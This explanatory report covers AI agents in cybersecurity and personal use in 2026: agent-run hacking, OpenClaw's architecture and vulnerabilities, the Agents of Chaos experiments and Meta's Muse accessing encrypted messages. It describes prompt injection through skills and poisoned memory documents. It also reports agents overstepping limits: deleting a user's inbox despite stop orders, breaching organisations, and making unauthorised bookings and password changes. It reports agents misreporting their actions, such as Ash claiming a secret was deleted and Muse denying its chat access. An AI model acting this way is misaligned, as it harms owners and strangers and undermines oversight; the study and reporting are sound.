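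One finding in the first RAND study suggests that tools do matter in their own right. Chatbots helped novices most with the opening questions of a challenge, when they needed basic knowledge and encouragement. They helped less with carrying out the later steps, which an agent takes over.

AISI's own tests cover attacks that a chatbot could not carry out. Its testers place an agent inside a simulated company network and measure how far it gets. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models exceeded that trend. But the simulated networks were small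 and had no defenders, and the agents started with access to them. AISI says this evidence does not show how the models would perform against defended systems.

Evidence from real attackers is less clear about how much technical skill matters. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised the AI's work rather than for their technical skill. But Cisco's security research group, Talos, found that existing skill made a large difference in the cases it examined, and that novices produced malicious software of limited use.

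Many attackers also still use AI mainly for writing. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Anthropic study, 67.3 percent of the banned accounts used it to produce attack tools such as malware. A chatbot with no connections can do much of that. Connections seem to matter most for how many victims an attacker can handle and how much skill a whole attack takes. The evidence for the effect on skill comes mainly from tests.

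### Attacks by agents in 2026

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public database of reported attacks in which AI use is confirmed or credibly suspected. It separates cases in which the AI only assisted a person from those in which it carried out some of the attack itself.

| Year | Reported attacks with AI | AI carried out part or all of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
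| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Only 146 of the database's 289 cases since 2023 have the top grade for evidence. The database also counts published reports, so some of the increase may reflect greater interest from journalists and security firms, but that alone would not easily explain why the share of attacks carried out by AI has nearly tripled in a year.

Organisations other than Anthropic also reported such attacks in 2026. In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks involving AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026)). The FBI warned the same month that criminals with little technical expertise were using ARTEX, a freely available agent program for security testing, against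 companies and governments (ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026)). In another operation, hackers used 44 agents against at least 19 organisations, most of them in Japan (NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*).

Also in November, Google announced what it called the first fully automated attack, which it attributed to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Their agents searched for weaknesses and exploited them without human involvement. Google had found the system on an exposed server and inferred from its activity that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites (Kumari, *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*). These findings make Anthropic's description of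 GTG-1002 more plausible, but they can't confirm its percentages.

Anthropic reported in September that agents carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its latest set of cases. It chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't represent typical misuse. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more powerful Mythos models. In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

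Anthropic could ban these users because Claude runs as an online service. The system Google found also used models that ran on the operator's own hardware, where no provider can watch or intervene. Anyone can download such open-weight models, and AISI estimates that the best of them are four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. So even a closed-model developer that detected all misuse would delay many attackers by less than a year.

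### Breaches by agents under test

Agents have also broken into real systems when no attacker was directing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026) describes the attack as autonomous but apparently not a deliberate criminal operation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). All these agents were being tested by or for their developers, whereas GTG-1002 and the Nx attackers used products already on sale.

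### What defenders gain

Anthropic justifies releasing such models by arguing that the same abilities help both attackers and defenders. Its investigators used Claude to analyse data from the GTG-1002 case. AISI had programming agents look for faults in its own cloud systems and found several settings that needed correcting. AISI's methods that involved more human work gave more useful results.

Defenders have some advantages. They know their own systems, can give an agent the full source code, and can search for faults before a product goes on sale. One repair by a software maker can protect millions of customers. Developers can also give defenders early access to a powerful model, as long as they keep it from attackers in the meantime. Google's researchers say in ETV Bharat that current attack tools are fast but leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect.

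But a fault that a defender has found can do just as much harm until someone repairs it. Google found that attackers can now turn a newly released security update into an attack within hours, while many organisations take far longer to install one. People were also slow to respond after the Nx attack, even though the danger was public. More than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the leaked data, almost 90 percent of the exposed GitHub keys in Wiz's sample still worked. The share fell to about 5 percent only after GitHub cancelled keys on a large scale.

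Attackers can use agents to respond to defences, too. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, altered it until they no longer did. Detection used to set a tool's makers back by weeks or months of work, and this kind of automation could make the setback trivial. Mistakes also matter less to attackers, who can abandon a failed intrusion and move on. A defender's agent can do harm by mistake, for example by shutting down a hospital's booking system, so people have to check its decisions.

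The tests by RAND and AISI can't determine whether attackers or defenders gain more, because nobody was defending the systems. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks. Until there are results from such tests, the speed of repair is probably the best guide to who benefits. A phone that installs updates automatically gets AI-assisted repairs without any effort by its owner. A small company with an old server and no security staff gets few of these repairs, and agents have made it easier for attackers to find that server.

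## OpenClaw, early 2026: an assistant with full access to its owner's computer

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built it by himself and published the first version in November 2025. Anyone could download it with all its functions switched on. OpenAI, by contrast, had introduced the first ChatGPT plugins with a waiting list and a browser that could only read pages.

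By January 2026 Steinberger was calling his agent Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Three days later he renamed it OpenClaw.

### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw supplies everything except the model. The owner usually connects it to a commercial model, such as Claude or GPT, and pays the provider for its use. A program called the gateway runs continuously on the owner's computer. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), when a message arrives, the gateway assembles the context from the chat history, the permitted tools and other material, and then queries the model. OpenClaw then uses the same loop of tool calls as other agents.

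However, OpenClaw's tool calls can reach much further because it can use the command line, a text window through which a user can install software, change settings or delete files. On a personal computer, it has access by default to all local files, credentials and services, according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026).

OpenClaw also acts when nobody has sent it a message. Every 30 minutes, the gateway runs the model with a checklist of things that may need attention, such as new email. Owners can schedule other tasks for set times. Plain text files hold the agent's personality, operating instructions and facts about the owner. The gateway adds these files to the context on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them, including its own instructions.

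Early users were impressed by how much these agents could do unprompted. According to Fortune (2026), Steinberger's agents transcribed voice messages and checked on him after surgery, although he had not programmed them to do either. All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, describes an agent that negotiated thousands of dollars off the price of a vehicle by email while its owner slept.

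### How many people installed it

OpenClaw became famous within days at the end of January. Its code, published on GitHub, collected 60,000 stars in 72 hours, according to the United Nations University. In a blog post, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 stars and two million visitors in a single week (iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI*). By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars, and people had copied the code 47,700 times to modify or keep it.

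None of these numbers measures installations. A star is a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add without trying the software, and one person can install OpenClaw on several machines without copying the code on GitHub. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. But one owner can run many agents, and at first the site had no way to check whether a poster was an agent.

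The number of contributors is a better guide to serious use. The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes Steinberger as saying that over 18,000 people reported a problem or proposed a change in eight months, and that almost 3,000 had contributed code. Most people who use a program never do any of these things, so OpenClaw probably had at least tens of thousands of users, though far fewer than ChatGPT.

### Installations open to strangers

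An owner can connect the agent's gateway to the internet to reach the agent from elsewhere. If the gateway doesn't require a password, anyone who finds its address can give the agent orders. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026), citing the news site Mashable, reports that 63 percent of internet-connected OpenClaw installations lacked authentication. This figure probably excludes people who kept the gateway private, so it can't be applied to all users.

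Even owners who kept the gateway private were vulnerable to a flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-25253. If the owner clicked a malicious link or visited a malicious site, OpenClaw's control page sent the gateway's access key to the attacker. The attacker could then connect to the gateway, switch off restrictions and run commands on the computer. GitLab, a platform for software developers, explains that limiting the gateway to the owner's machine did not help, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection.

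This attack exploited a common kind of programming error in a web page and did not involve the model. The consequences were unusually serious because the key gave access to everything the agent could reach.

The Hacker News (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and reports that the project fixed it on 30 January. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25253* reports that the project published its warning a day later and that all versions before the fix had the flaw. The project was much faster than Microsoft, which took four months to fix EchoLeak in Copilot. But Microsoft could repair Copilot for every customer on its own servers, whereas each OpenClaw owner had to install the new version. Someone who had set up the agent out of curiosity and forgotten about it would have stayed exposed.

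Automatic updates would solve that problem but could also deliver malicious code. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* advised people to turn off automatic downloads for software that updates through npm, a public library of programs, and to review each update first. Attackers had used npm in August 2025 to distribute the malicious versions of Nx. The advice is sensible for a university with security staff, but few home users can review an update.

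### Add-ons from a public store

Owners can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are folders that contain instructions for particular tasks and sometimes include programs. They can write a skill themselves, have the agent write one, or install one from ClawHub, a public store that anyone can contribute to.

A malicious skill has two advantages over a planted email. The owner chose to install it, so the agent has good reason to follow its instructions, and it stays on the computer until someone removes it. Cisco's AI security researchers tested a third-party skill and found that it exfiltrated data and used prompt injection without the user's knowledge. They also concluded that the store did not check submissions adequately. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had shown earlier that attacking owners through skill-sharing sites was trivial (Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce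 pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*).

*Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* also cites an analysis of 31,000 agent skills, 26 percent of which contained exploitable vulnerabilities. Most of these skills were not necessarily malware, since an honest author can create a vulnerability through carelessness, for instance by letting text from a web page reach the command line unchecked. Such skills are still dangerous to the assistant's owner, and a search for known malware will not find them.

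Phone makers face a similar problem with apps, but a phone confines each app to its own permissions. An OpenClaw skill works through the agent, so a recipe finder could use the same mailbox and files as a skill for managing invoices.

### Memory that outlasts a conversation

A planted instruction in Bing Chat usually lasted only until the end of the conversation, but OpenClaw keeps daily logs and a file of long-term memories on the computer. If the agent copies planted text into one of these files, the text can return to the agent's context in a later session, after the original email or web page is gone. The owner may then see the agent act strangely with no recent message to explain it.

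Shapira and colleagues recorded a case in which the instruction arrived well after the agent had come to trust its source. A researcher persuaded Ash, one of their test agents, to help write a "constitution" in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to do certain things, so anyone who inspected the constitution on the day Ash agreed to it would have found nothing wrong. Ash then tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server and passed the document on to other agents.

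On the study's website, Shapira (2026) argues that no improvement in the model will stop an agent from trusting a document that someone else controls. This may be too pessimistic, since Ash rejected many cruder attempts and a better model might notice that a holiday shouldn't involve shutting down other agents. An owner can't rely on that, though, and a more dependable precaution is to let agents store only copies of outside documents, so that later changes to the originals have no effect.

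The user can also edit OpenClaw's memory files, as *Agents Unleashed* points out, which is one advantage over hidden memory. An owner who suspects a planted instruction can open the files in any text editor and delete it. This helps only people who know that the files exist and what belongs in them.

### The deleted inbox

The best-known accident with OpenClaw involved no attacker. Summer Yue directs research on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*). The same process had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

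The agent began deleting emails from Yue's real inbox. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes her screenshots, in which the agent said it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on, so she ran to the computer it was running on and shut the agent down there.

Yue blamed compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long session with a summary, usually written by the model. If the context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500, a test inbox of 50 emails would fill an eighth of the window, and the user's first message would stay in the context word for word. A real inbox would fill the window after fewer than 400 emails. The summary might then record the task and the progress but omit the condition that the agent had to wait for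 approval. The next run of the model would start without that condition in its context.

To guard against this, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information in its memory files before compaction. But the model has to identify what is important, and a short condition in the first message is easy to miss among hundreds of emails.

Compaction could plausibly explain why the agent lost Yue's first instruction, but not why it continued after her later orders to stop. OpenClaw may not have added those orders to the context while it was working through a series of tool calls, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Yue had also removed all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one (Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

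Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question repeated the instruction, so a model with no trace of the original message could have given the same answer.

Accounts of the damage also differ. The Indian Express writes that the agent deleted all of Yue's emails, while the agent wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only an attempt to delete emails. Most mail services keep trashed emails for some time, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

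Afterwards the agent wrote a new rule into its long-term memory that it must show the plan and get approval before any bulk action. The rule would survive compaction because it was in a file. But the model could still disregard the rule, and the agent could edit the file. If Yue had given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it, the agent could not have deleted any email, even if it ignored her instruction.

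Other agents caused trouble for people who had never installed OpenClaw. Root.cz reports that after the software engineer Chris Boyd connected his agent to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and random contacts. Jack Luo, a computer science student, discovered that his agent had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening matches. The news agency AFP found that another profile on the site used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent. In August an agent reportedly broke into a gym's booking system and removed someone from a waiting list (Bonk, 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*).

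### Six agents among twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* is the most detailed study of how OpenClaw agents behave among people. The researchers ran six agents for two weeks in February 2026, four using Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own cloud virtual machine, and access to email, the command line and the chat service Discord. The researchers placed no restrictions on its tools. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

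In the first case, a researcher told Ash a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. Under pressure, and after asking for confirmation twice, it reset its whole email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

Another agent, Jarvis, managed the email of a fictional owner. It refused a researcher's direct request for a social security number that appeared in one of the emails. When the same researcher asked for the full text of the emails, Jarvis disclosed the number along with bank and medical details.

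Apart from these two cases and the altered constitution, the study describes seven other failures.

| What a researcher did | What happened | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for files, commands and email lists without being the owner | Three agents complied with most requests, and one handed over a list of 124 emails | Kimi, Claude |
| Set up two agents to answer each other's messages | The exchange went on for about an hour | Kimi |
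| Sent a series of large attachments | The agent's email stopped working, with no warning to the owner | Claude |
| Set politically sensitive tasks, including a news story about a Hong Kong activist | The agent returned an unexplained error | Kimi |
| Reproached an agent for a real breach of privacy | The agent gave in to growing demands and finally agreed to leave the server | Kimi |
| Used the owner's display name in a new channel | The agent overwrote its own files and gave the impostor control | Kimi |
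| Posed as the owner and invented an emergency | The agent sent false warnings to all its contacts | Kimi |

The impostor succeeded because Ash relied on the displayed name. In other situations, the agents were harder to fool. Ash rejected more than 14 versions of prompt injection, including disguised commands and instructions inside images, and refused to forge the sender of an email. Jarvis declined to alter stored emails. After a researcher made the same suspicious request to both Claude agents, one warned the other, and they agreed to be more careful.

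The same two agents also rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They checked by asking the owner on Discord, through an account the impostor had supposedly taken over. The claim was false, but if it had been true, the same check would have led the agents to obey the impostor and ignore their owner.

Shapira and colleagues set out to prove that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. The study is also not a fair comparison of the models. Kimi agents appear in nine of the ten failures and Claude agents in two, but the researchers tested Ash, a Kimi agent, far more than any other. According to the website, the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked", which makes their obedience to strangers less surprising.

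In other respects, the experiment may have understated the danger. The agents ran on isolated machines with their own accounts, whereas an agent on a personal computer can reach years of private files. They were also less independent than OpenClaw's reputation suggests. They often needed help installing software, their scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, and they tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work alone. A more reliable version would need less supervision, so a mistake might go further before anyone noticed.

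### Repairs, restrictions and new backers

OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, was easier to install and use. The technology site The Register criticised it because the sandbox for untrusted code was still off by default and because OpenClaw stored passwords and access keys without encryption.

Others have built more secure versions. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a study of attacks on such agents, lists SeClaw, ZeroClaw and NemoClaw, which comes from the chip maker Nvidia. NanoClaw, which runs each agent in a closed-off environment, is aimed at businesses. Some researchers have proposed a layer that holds risky commands until a person approves them. This blocked more attacks than OpenClaw did alone but still missed some disguised commands, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026).

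China's government responded most firmly. In February its industry ministry warned that badly configured agents could expose users to attacks and data breaches. In March the authorities restricted OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Meanwhile, several local governments announced measures to build an industry around the software, as Tencent and other Chinese companies introduced services based on it. The restrictions therefore did little to slow its spread outside the sensitive offices they protected.

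In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI to work on personal agents. He had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project, according to Fortune. OpenClaw passed to a non-profit foundation, which OpenAI promised to support. In June, *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, by Osawa and Drew, described volunteers struggling to keep up with demand. In September the software company Red Hat began sponsoring the foundation to help make OpenClaw suitable for businesses (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

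The foundation manages the project but can't control how people use it. OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, so existing installations would keep running even if the foundation closed.

### The case for running your own agent

Supporters say OpenClaw gives people control that commercial assistants take away. Steinberger described it as a project for people who "want a way to own their data", in a post quoted in Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger*. Owners can choose the model, decide what to connect and keep the agent's memory on their own computer. The code is public, so anyone can check what it does.

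The claim about data is only partly true. The files stay on the owner's computer, but whatever the agent reads goes to the model, and most owners use a model on someone else's servers. If Claude sorts the owner's email, Anthropic receives the text of that email. An owner can avoid this by running an open-weight model locally, but that takes a powerful computer and some skill. OpenClaw at least allows this, unlike Copilot and Gemini.

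Public code helped with security. Outside researchers found CVE-2026-25253 about two months after the first release, and the project fixed it before the details became widely known. Shapira and colleagues could also read the agents' files and logs to compare what the agent Ash reported with what it had done. Outsiders can seldom do this with a closed assistant.

But the agent deleted Yue's inbox because of how the model responded to a particular context, not because of an instruction in OpenClaw's code. Nobody can predict such a response by reading the code or, so far, the model's billions of numerical values. Inspecting the code is also little use to owners who can't program. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

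Control over permissions is the best of these arguments, because a careful owner can give the agent a separate computer, its own email address and read-only access to a calendar. An owner who does this is probably safer than someone who accepts a company's defaults. But many owners seem to have been less careful, since 63 percent of internet-connected installations had no authentication. Even Yue, whose job is to study how AI goes wrong, made what she called a "rookie mistake".

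### A release without stages

OpenClaw partly supports the argument for iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system in stages and correcting it along the way. Public use and outside testing exposed serious faults within weeks. But nobody could limit the number of users while the developers fixed the faults, or withdraw the software if the fixes failed. The developers could only publish a new version and hope that people installed it.

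The companies that make the models can train them to refuse dangerous actions, watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the hackers who used Claude Code. But they can't change what an agent has permission to do on its owner's computer, and an owner who loses access to one model can switch to another.

At first, OpenClaw was hard to install, which kept out most people without technical skills and accidentally limited its early use, as a staged release would have. During the Super Bowl in February, a company called AI.com advertised an easy version for people without those skills. Willison (2026) found that visitors to its site could only reserve a name, and thought the product looked like vaporware. Version 2.0 then made OpenClaw itself easier to install but left the sandbox off by default.

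OpenClaw also influenced companies that release their products in stages. When Steinberger joined OpenAI, Sam Altman said he expected personal agents to quickly become core to OpenAI's products. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May his company was testing a desktop program based on it. A developer working alone had shown that many people wanted an agent with very broad access, which gave larger companies a reason to offer one before the faults had been fixed.

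## Meta's Muse, autumn 2026: device permissions and private messages

Meta modelled its personal agent Muse on OpenClaw, according to BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*, and promoted it to the more than 3.6 billion users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 18 November 2026, ten weeks after the launch, Reuters reported that Muse had read encrypted messages, made up purchases and sent users chats that seemed meant for other people. By then it had more than 10 million downloads. None of these cases involved an attacker. Muse could read the encrypted messages because of device permissions granted during initial setup, and some users had not realised what those permissions allowed.

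### The decision to launch

Meta postponed the launch in April because it needed more time to improve security. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, said the extra work had brought Muse up to the minimum safety level for a release, but that nobody could guarantee it would never make a mistake.

The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* reports that Zuckerberg met two senior executives in August to discuss Instinct, a popular agent from a startup with 14 employees. According to people with knowledge of the meeting, he said Muse was ready despite the risks. The executives knew of a recent test in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta denies that pressure from Instinct drove the decision to release Muse and points to the months of delay. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can hold a product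 back for security and then lose patience when a competitor appears.

In the week of the launch, one employee praised Muse for its help on a honeymoon in Indonesia. Another reported that Muse, when asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, had got around its safety restrictions and exposed a user's iCloud photos.

### What Meta's employees reported

Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. Many came from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds Muse.

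| What employees reported | What is known about it |
|---|---|
| A reminder to answer a sister's message on Signal, an app the employee had not connected | Muse can read Signal messages on some devices, as later tests confirmed |
| Balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab, in a chat about fishing weather | Origin unknown; the employee had never discussed banking with Muse |
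| A message about a parent's control over who could see their child's data | Origin unknown; the employee had never raised the subject |
| An offer to message the seller of a coffee table | Origin unknown; it raised concern about a leak between accounts |
| A non-refundable Airbnb booking without permission | Known only from the employee's post |
| Transactions that never took place, and false prices for real purchases | Some of these errors cost employees money |

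People outside Meta also reported problems. According to NDTV Profit, the YouTuber Matt Robb said that Muse exposed his address while handling a Facebook Marketplace sale, and that a buyer turned up while he was away. Meta was reportedly looking into the case.

These reports don't show how often Muse fails. A group for reporting problems overrepresents them, and two dozen posts are few compared with 10 million downloads. A Meta spokesperson also said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public, so some of the faults may never have reached ordinary users (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*). On the other hand, many users would not know where to report a strange message, or would assume they had forgotten something.

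### Leaks or hallucinations

The messages about bank balances and childcare could contain another user's data, or the model could have invented them. A leak would be far more serious, because it would mean Meta had failed to keep users' accounts separate.

Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the incidents isolated, and said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations and that the company had already addressed them. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early November a member of the Muse team had suggested a cause to colleagues. Built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, the team member suggested, so the model has to write something even when there is no news, and a bank update is the kind of message a personal assistant might send. The team member added that the inventions tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such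 as money and security.

This explanation is plausible, but Reuters could not establish whether it accounted for the bank balances. Ma writes that the random messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but does not say who confirmed this or how.

The precision of the figures doesn't show that they are real, since a model can invent cents as easily as dollars. Finding a Capital One customer with exactly $2,722.58 wouldn't prove much either. There are only a million possible amounts below $10,000, and a large bank has many millions of accounts, so some customer would probably match by chance. Finding one person with both balances would be strong evidence of a leak. Meta could check more directly by looking at the context the model had when it wrote the message. If the figures were not there, the model probably made them up.

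The timing of the reports raises some doubt about how well Meta understood the fault. In late September a team member publicly attributed a similar report to a temporary glitch and said Meta had fixed it the same day. But employees reported such messages from mid-September into November, so either the repair was incomplete or Muse had more than one fault.

### How Muse read Signal messages

Signal, a competitor to Meta's WhatsApp, is a messaging app popular with people who care about privacy. The employee who received the reminder about her sister's message wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". Reuters described her post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce the access. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device.

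| Device | Permissions Muse used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | notification access | Muse retrieved the message text |
| Mac | accessibility and screenshots | Muse went to Signal, captured the conversation on the screen and extracted the text |
| iPhone | none | the request failed |

Unlike the employee, the testers had asked Muse to look at messages, so their tests show that it could read Signal but not how often it does so without being asked.

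Muse has a list of connectors, and Signal did not need to be on it. Device permissions appear in a separate list, in the operating system's settings. On Android, the sister's message could have reached Muse like this:

1. The sister's phone encrypts the message, and the employee's phone decrypts it.
2. Signal gives the text to Android so that the phone can display a notification.
3. Android makes the notification available to every app with notification access, including Muse.
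4. Muse's software adds the text to the agent's context, and the model writes a reminder to reply.

Muse doesn't have to open Signal in this process. In Yair's attacks, a stranger's message could reach Gemini through the same permission.

The iPhone blocked the request because Apple gives apps less freedom there. Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* explains that, by default, no iPhone app can read another app's data. An operating system can therefore prevent this kind of access, but doing so makes the agent less capable. The protection covers only the iPhone, so if the owner also runs Muse on a Mac, the agent may collect messages there.

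### What device permissions allow

People granted permissions like these to ordinary programs long before there were agents.

| Permission | Usual purpose | What an agent can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification access | displaying and managing alerts | the text of new messages from any app that shows previews |
| Accessibility | helping people with disabilities operate a computer | the ability to read and control other apps |
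| Screen capture | taking screenshots and sharing the screen | anything on the display, including an open conversation |
| Full Disk Access on a Mac | backing up the whole computer | all files, including data from Mail, Messages and the Safari browser |

A Mac app gets Full Disk Access only if the user switches it on in the settings, according to Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*. A backup program with this access copies a folder of letters without interpreting them, but an agent can read the letters, connect them with the user's calendar and act on what it finds. Someone who has safely given a backup program this access for ten years may not expect an agent to do this.

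Permissions can also give an agent more access together than they do separately. With screen capture alone, an agent sees only what the user has opened, but if it also has accessibility access, it can open a conversation itself and scroll back through it.

### Whether users had agreed

Meta says Muse needs to see and use people's computers to work for them, and that it reaches other apps only through permissions they have explicitly granted. On Android, users must opt in to notification access, as Google also pointed out. On a Mac, they must allow accessibility access and screen recording, then confirm this in the settings.

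One Meta employee, however, wrote that Muse had notification access by default on Android. He may have been using a non-public version, or he may have clicked through a setup screen and forgotten it. Reuters' tests don't resolve this.

Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, called the release of agents with such wide access "technologically reckless". She wants app developers to be able to mark their apps as off-limits, AI companies to respect the mark, and operating system makers to enforce it. Apple warned that using accessibility tools for unintended purposes could put personal information at risk. Apple and Google said they were considering ways to give people more control over what they authorise.

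Meta is right that an agent can't operate a computer without seeing the screen, and that users had to do something to allow this. But permission to manage notifications is not obviously permission to read a sister's messages and comment on them. Even Meta employees, who probably know the product better than most customers, were surprised. Meta has also assured users that they fully control which apps they connect. If Muse can use device permissions to reach an app the user hasn't connected, users can't tell from their list of connected apps what Muse can read.

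Signal has an interest in this dispute because it competes with WhatsApp and took part in the tests. Still, anyone with Muse and a phone can repeat the tests, and Meta has explained the access rather than denied it.

### Why encryption doesn't help

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices in a conversation can decrypt its messages. Signal's servers and the networks in between pass on encrypted text. But the app has to decrypt a message before displaying it, and from then on the operating system decides which other programs can see the notification, the screen or the files. Shivam points out in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that an agent with the right permissions can read messages without the encryption keys or access to Signal's servers.

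The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* summarizes Whittaker's argument that an agent with access to decrypted text makes encryption irrelevant to privacy. This is slightly overstated. Encryption still stops a network operator from reading the messages, and Signal still has no readable copies to hand over. But encryption no longer protects the messages from the agent's provider or from anyone who obtains the provider's data. Signal also can't delete a copy on another company's server, even if the sender set the message to disappear after an hour.

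Notifications were already a privacy risk before Muse. Techlore reports that Android stores notification content in local databases, outside the app that produced it. Users can reduce the risk by hiding message text in notifications, but they then have to open the app to see whether a message is urgent.

A year earlier, Meta had stressed that its AI features in messaging apps could not read messages unless users explicitly sent them to the assistant, according to *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025). That applied to assistants inside WhatsApp and Messenger, but an agent that works through the operating system can read messages even if the messaging app doesn't give it access.

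### The people on the other side of the conversation

The employee's sister had not agreed to give Muse access to her message, even if the employee had knowingly given it access to her notifications. She chose an encrypted app, wrote to one person, and had no way of knowing that another company's software would process the message. Apple warned developers in an October post that broad access can also compromise the privacy of the people with whom users communicate (quoted in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*).

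One objection is that recipients have always been able to share private messages. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *chatgpt gets all up in your imessages*, about a tool that connects ChatGPT to Apple's messaging service, treats this mainly as a question of trust between people. On any app, including Signal, your contacts could already take a screenshot and store it in a company's cloud.

An agent makes this more likely, though. A friend who takes a screenshot has decided to copy a particular message, usually for a reason. An agent with notification access can read every message as it arrives, and the friend may not know, in which case the sender can't rely on the friend's discretion.

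Large groups are especially exposed because an agent on any one participant's device can be enough to reveal the chat. If each of the 20 other members of a group chat has a 5 percent chance of running an agent that can read it, the chance that at least one of them does is 64 percent. A member who is careful with their own phone can limit this exposure only by writing less or leaving the group.

### The September dispute over Apple Messages

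Two months before the Reuters report, Jason Aten, a technology columnist for the magazine Inc., accused Muse of reading his private messages on a Mac. On 19 September Muse sent him a notification with an idea for an article, which came from a conversation in Apple's Messages app in which he had told a colleague why he was keeping last year's iPhone. The notification also mentioned an editor's message about a Monday deadline, according to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*.

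Aten asked Muse how it knew this. Muse answered that the Mac app could see incoming notifications but had no access to his chat history. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that he then found a record on his Mac indicating that Muse had been synchronising with the Messages database and had reached row 187,462.

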